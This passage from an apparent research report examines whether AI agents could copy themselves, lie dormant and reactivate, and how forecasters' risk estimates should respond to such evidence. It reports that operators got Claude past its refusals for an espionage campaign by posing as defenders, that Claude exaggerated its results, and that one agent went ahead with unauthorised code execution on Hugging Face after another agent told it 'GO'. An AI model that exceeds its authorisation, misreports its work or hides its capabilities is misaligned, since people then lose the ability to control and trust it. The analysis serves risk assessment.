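If a human operator wants a network of dormant copies, it hardly matters whether the model would spread or hide without being told to. The useful evidence is then what criminals and states already do with AI agents.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, and got into a few. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm, which shows that lying to a model can get it to do work it would otherwise refuse. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation itself, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions. It also exaggerated its results, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

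Criminals have also started using AI in attacks. *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google disrupted a group that had tried to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. Google believes the group planned a large-scale attack. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, handling technical problems and changing network addresses without an operator.

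These cases are mostly about speed. Somebody who can steal thousands of credentials in an afternoon has little reason to hide an agent for six months and hope that it survives. Waiting makes more sense for a state preparing for a conflict, as Volt Typhoon's intrusions suggest, but such a state can already do that without AI. It would find a dormant agent useful mainly for acting at more sites at once than its staff could handle.

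OpenAI's researchers expect operators to copy what OpenAI's agents did by accident. Michael Dalton told a security conference in August that attackers will deliberately deploy "offensive agent collectives" of the same kind, according to Axios. The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how such a group would respond to orders. One agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead.

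Such obedience would help an operator wake a dormant network, but it would also help anyone who wanted to send a false order. The agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action by mistake. At least 19 had published keys by 13 July, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Older malware such as Conficker checked a signature before accepting a command. An operator would do better to have a conventional program make that check than to rely on the agent's judgement.

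An operator who had spent a year placing copies would also have to worry about losing control of them if they started improvising as soon as they were activated. OpenAI's agents drifted from their assigned tasks into the group's projects, got in one another's way and overloaded the server they depended on.

### Whether it has happened outside a test

There is no documented case of an AI agent copying itself onto other people's machines, lying dormant there and becoming active again. Matsuoka's search, which ended in August 2026, also found no complete case of his related scenario. AISI wrote in the same month that there was no clear sign of the behaviour it had seen in tests occurring outside them. The incidents that companies and outside researchers disclosed in September and October do not fit the description either. They involved messages on wikis, break-ins during tests and, in one case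 Willison cites, Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence against there being a few hidden agents, because messages on public web pages went unexplained for four months. There has also been little time for a case to occur and be discovered. The first public demonstration of an open-weight model breaking into a server and installing itself there was in May 2026, so a copy that somebody hid that month and set to wake after a year would still be dormant.

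## What forecasters say, and how the evidence should change an estimate

There is no known case of a dormant network of AI agents, so nobody can estimate the danger from how often such networks have led to disaster. The only probabilities available are people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many of these since 2022, and in two of its studies participants also said how much they would change their estimates in response to news about self-replicating or power-seeking AI.

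### Why two informed groups disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI, many of them safety researchers, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the participants debated online and in video calls, and tried to identify possible events before 2030 that would change their forecasts.

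The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the political response to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

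An existential catastrophe is far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median answers were 32% and 1%. A consistent forecaster would give at least as high a probability to AI killing more than 10% of people over the same period, because any event that kills 60% also kills 10%. But these forecasts run to 2100, and only a small part of the risk may fall before 2035.

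### The 2030 question about replication

One of the 37 possible events that the participants forecast is close to this report's subject. They forecast whether ARC Evals, now METR, or a project with similar aims would conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evaluators could show this in the real world or in tests that closely imitate it.

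| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators reach this conclusion by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they do | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they don't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The sceptics thought the finding very unlikely, but it would have raised their median estimate tenfold. The concerned group's median would hardly have changed. These medians come from different people, and no one person could consistently hold the concerned group's figures, because someone who starts at 25% and would stay there after a "yes" must also stay there after a "no".

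An appendix to the same study summarises the typical change differently, with a "yes" raising the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 0.25% and the concerned group's from 22.9% to 30.5%. On either summary, a "yes" would raise the sceptics' forecast by a larger factor but still leave it far below the concerned group's.

Individual answers varied much more. Five concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous model clever enough to pass such a test would hide its ability, so a model that openly passed was probably safe. Two sceptics would have raised theirs to 5%. One of them, who started at 0.02%, was thinking of an "undetectable, unhuntable AGI virus that works in secret".

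None of the 37 questions is about dormant copies. Besides the sceptic's virus, the closest is a remark by a concerned participant who thought a "yes" unlikely. She pointed out that some copies would have to stay undetected after people tried to shut the model down. Cloud services keep logs that would reveal the copies, so the model would probably have to break into other hardware, which she also thought would be hard.

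Rosenberg and colleagues compared the questions by their value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast. If *p* is the old forecast and *q* the new one, the size of the move is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). They calculated this for "yes" and for "no", then averaged the two, weighting each by how likely the participant thought that answer was. They expressed the result as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

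On this scale, the replication question was worth 1.35% to the median concerned participant and 0.90% to the median sceptic. Both values are low, but the question was among the better ones, and it reduced disagreement between the two groups more than any other. For a typical pair, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no", which would reassure the concerned group.

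A question about cyberattacks was even less informative to the participants. The scenario was that at least half of the ten costliest attacks before 2030 would rely on AI, and that a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. The concerned group's median estimate was 21% whether or not this happened. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, but their answers suggest they did not see costly cyberattacks as a sign of approaching extinction.

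### Whether the 2026 experiments meet the wording

The replication experiments of 2026 don't yet meet the wording of the 2030 question. They come closest on replication, since Palisade's agents installed working copies on new servers after a single written instruction. However, the models that copied themselves were fairly small open-weight ones, and the strongest models installed a different model instead of themselves. The agents also acquired computing power, but from servers where the researchers had planted flaws. The experiments provide almost no evidence on evading shutdown, because no team tried to find and remove hidden copies.

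Some participants foresaw this kind of ambiguity. One sceptic said models might have all three abilities "but only barely", and another thought safety organisations had an incentive to announce a positive result. A third would have given a far lower probability if the question had required a model to do these things unprompted in the real world.

Even so, the sceptics' 1% estimate now looks much too low. Four years remain before the deadline, and agents can already do much of what the replication part requires. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated AI. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

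### Questions that experts thought would matter

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find more informative questions. They interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or its risks, and asked each to name events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewer arranged the events in a tree whose branches show how the estimate changes if an event happens. The connections did not have to be causal, so an event could be included just as a warning sign.

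The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 experiment, spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones. Eleven concerned experts answered random selections of the questions, so only four to six of them answered each one. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. None of the 15 questions in the main ratings is about dormant copies.

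One of the 15 does mention self-propagation. In that scenario, an AI system that cost more than $5 million seeks power, and developers try to disable or destroy it for that reason by 2050. The superforecasters thought this 38% likely and said that, if it happened, they would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2.4 on average. The experts thought it 54% likely, with a multiplier of 1.4.

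These multipliers are a poor guide to the danger of hidden copies. Several behaviours would count towards a "yes", including an AI spreading itself, hacking, manipulating people, and taking control of bank accounts or weapons, so a "yes" might involve no copying. On a loose reading, OpenAI's decision to stop its agents after they attacked Hugging Face might already count, because of the hacking. The question also requires the developers to notice the behaviour and respond, so a network that stayed hidden would not produce a "yes".

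### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, which is almost exactly the threshold used here. The experts gave one forecast for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

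| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. It did not publish a figure for 2035, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 0.3% by 2035 with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. No forecaster gave those numbers, and the risk may not build up evenly, but they give a rough scale for judging any change to the estimate.

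With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

The same survey included a much smaller "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened at all, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035.

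Using that number for a catastrophe would be a serious mistake. An accident that killed 50 people would count as a major harm event, whereas the 10% threshold for a catastrophe requires more than 16 million times as many deaths. A network of hidden agents could much more plausibly cause the smaller event. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and a worm ten times as costly as NotPetya would be large enough to qualify as major harm.

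The survey closed before most of the year's news about escaping agents, including the attack on Hugging Face in July and the experiment on household devices in October. Some respondents may have changed their minds since.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run jointly with the institute, that shows how much forecasters' views depend on AI progress in general. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid or a halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold. Replication was not part of that assumption, so forecasters will raise their estimates on news of faster progress whether or not agents can copy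 themselves.

### How much one discovery should change an estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 2%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI agents will be able to copy themselves, hide for months and then resume work. If they can, she gives catastrophe a 5% chance. All three numbers are invented, but together they fix a fourth, because her 2% must be the weighted average of the two possibilities:

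2% = (30% × 5%) + (70% × *x*)

The first part comes to 1.5%, which leaves 0.5% for the second, so *x* is about 0.7%. Proof that agents have this capability would raise her estimate from 2% to 5%, and proof that they don't would lower it to 0.7%.

The forecaster's original 2% already includes some of the danger from hidden agents, so adding 5% to it after the discovery would count that danger twice. Before the news arrives, she also can't expect it to raise her estimate on average, because a 30% chance of going up by 3 percentage points balances a 70% chance of going down by about 1.3.

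Now take forecasters who agree with her about the 5% and the 0.7%, but not about how likely the capability is.

| Chance given to the capability beforehand | Estimate before the news | Estimate after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 5% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 5% |

They all end up at 5%, but the news surprises the first much more than the last, who mostly expected it. Someone who has followed the replication experiments closely may already be near the bottom of the table for simple copying, but probably not for staying hidden for months.

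The more likely a forecaster thought a discovery was, the less it can raise their estimate. A forecaster who gives the capability a 30% chance and catastrophe a 2% chance can't consistently put catastrophe above 6.7% if the capability exists, because 30% of 6.7% is already 2%. News that a person thought 30% likely can multiply their estimate by 3.3 at most, and news they thought 90% likely can multiply it by only 1.1. Anyone who says that a discovery they expect would raise the risk tenfold should have started with a higher estimate.

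Most evidence also falls short of proof. Palisade's experiment showed that agents can install copies, but did not show that the copies can hide. If the forecaster therefore raised the chance of the full capability from 30% to 45%, her estimate of catastrophe would go from 2% to about 2.6%, assuming she learned nothing else about AI from the experiment. Even this example may overstate how much such evidence should change an estimate. By the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, a definite answer would be worth about 9% of the maximum to her, whereas their replication question was worth about 1% to the median participant in each group.

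### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The jump from 2% to 5% can arise even when hidden agents do no harm, so it doesn't measure the harm they would do. Suppose AI progress is either rapid or slow, and only its speed affects the chance of catastrophe.

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of progress | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that agents gain the capability | 90% | 10% |
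| Chance of catastrophe, with or without the capability | 6.5% | 0.5% |

The overall chance is again 30% for the capability and 2% for catastrophe. Learning that agents have the capability raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, because they seldom gain it when progress is slow. The chance of catastrophe then rises to 5%, as before. In this example, though, even a fully effective ban on self-copying agents would not lower the risk, because the danger comes from the other things very capable AI can do.

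If the capability caused the whole difference, the same ban would cut the risk from 2% to 0.7%. The ban's true effect is probably somewhere in between. The arguments about weapons, computing power and recovery suggest that hidden copies alone would seldom be enough to kill a tenth of humanity, so most of any rise in the estimate probably reflects AI progress in general.

The forecasting studies can't separate an event's effect on the risk from what the event reveals about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their forecast assuming an event had happened, but did not tell them to hold everything else fixed. From the written explanations, they concluded that most people had taken into account what else the event would reveal. In their example, a forecaster might become more worried on hearing that the US government had passed new AI regulations, even if she thought they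 would help, because the government might have acted only after something alarming.

To isolate the effect of hiding, researchers would have to ask forecasters for the risk of catastrophe in two futures with equally capable AI models, one where agents could stay hidden for months and one where defenders reliably found them. The difference between the two forecasts would estimate how much hiding changes the risk. That estimate would still be a judgement, but it is the one someone needs when deciding whether to spend money on finding hidden agents.

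The distinction also affects how much a well-informed person should react to news. In the example, someone who already knows that progress is rapid estimates 6.5%, and hearing about the capability doesn't change that. By December 2026 there is plenty of other evidence about the speed of AI progress, so a new replication result adds less than it would have in 2023.

### What it means when nobody finds anything

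A forecaster watching for a sign of danger should normally worry less as time passes without one. How much less depends on whether she would have seen it. Suppose the forecaster with the 30% and 2% estimates waits a year, and nobody reports that agents have the capability.

| Chance that somebody would have reported it, if agents had it | Chance that agents have it after a silent year | Estimate of catastrophe |
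|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 1.9% |

A year with no warning signs is very reassuring if the tests are good and the monitoring is close, but means almost nothing if they are poor. The ability to stay hidden belongs near the bottom of the table, because nobody has published a test that lasts for months, and agents with little skill at hiding have already left messages on public websites for months before anyone outside noticed.

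The capability is probably more dangerous when people don't know about it. The forecaster's 5% might be an average of 3% if people discover the capability in time to prepare and 7% if they don't, with the two equally likely. An announcement would then raise her estimate only from 2% to 3%, and a year without one would lower it only to 1.8%. If she thought discovery would lead to much better defences, her estimate after an announcement could even be below 2%. Some concerned participants in the 2023 study reasoned this way. One said she would be a little less worried if evaluators were good enough to reveal the behaviour by 2030.

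A "no" on the 2030 question would be ambiguous for the same reason. Models might have lacked the abilities or concealed them, or evaluators might have thought the test too dangerous to run. The participant who would have dropped from 60% to 3% thought a "yes" unlikely partly because they doubted that anyone would test a powerful model in an open enough setting. So the drop in the concerned group's estimate after a "no" is reasonable for abilities that evaluators test thoroughly, but too large for the ability to hide.

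### How fragile the forecasts are

One person can have a large effect in studies this small. In the ratings that McCaslin and colleagues collected, the superforecasters' most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive many people of things such as money, votes or free movement. If the answer was yes, the superforecasters multiplied their estimated probability of extinction by 13 on average. But one of the eight raised the estimate from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven hardly changed theirs on average. In a later survey of seven of these forecasters, the average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25%, mainly because two people had changed their minds.

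Few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million. One sceptic in the 2023 study moved between the two, and said the last of several revisions was made "with frankly very little in the way of logic". In a group of sceptics, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimated risk but may reflect only rounding.

Small differences in wording or effort also change forecasts. The 2023 participants answered two nearly identical versions of the replication question, spending about ten minutes on one and about an hour on the other. The concerned group's median probability of a "yes" was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slower one. Another question asked them to suppose that AI would cause a deadly or very costly disaster by 2030, and then one at least ten times as large within three years. The group's median for existential catastrophe was then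 37% in the quick version, well above where it started, and 17% in the slower one, below where it started. A reader who saw only one version could misjudge whether the group thought such disasters would make existential catastrophe more or less likely.

Nobody knows whether people can make forecasts like these accurately. Most research on forecasting accuracy concerns political events within two years, and there is little evidence about forecasts that depend on another event happening first. The participants are also not a fair sample of informed opinion, since the institute chose the 2023 groups because they disagreed. Their medians help us understand how people reason about replication, but averaging the 20% and the 0.12% would not produce a meaningful estimate.

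The large 2026 panel's results depend less on the opinions of a few people, and its 10% threshold and explicit progress scenarios suit this question better. But its published results include no question about dormant copies, and its members still had to judge events without precedent. Its figures are a reasonable starting point for an estimate, but how much hidden agents should change that estimate depends mostly on the arguments and experiments.
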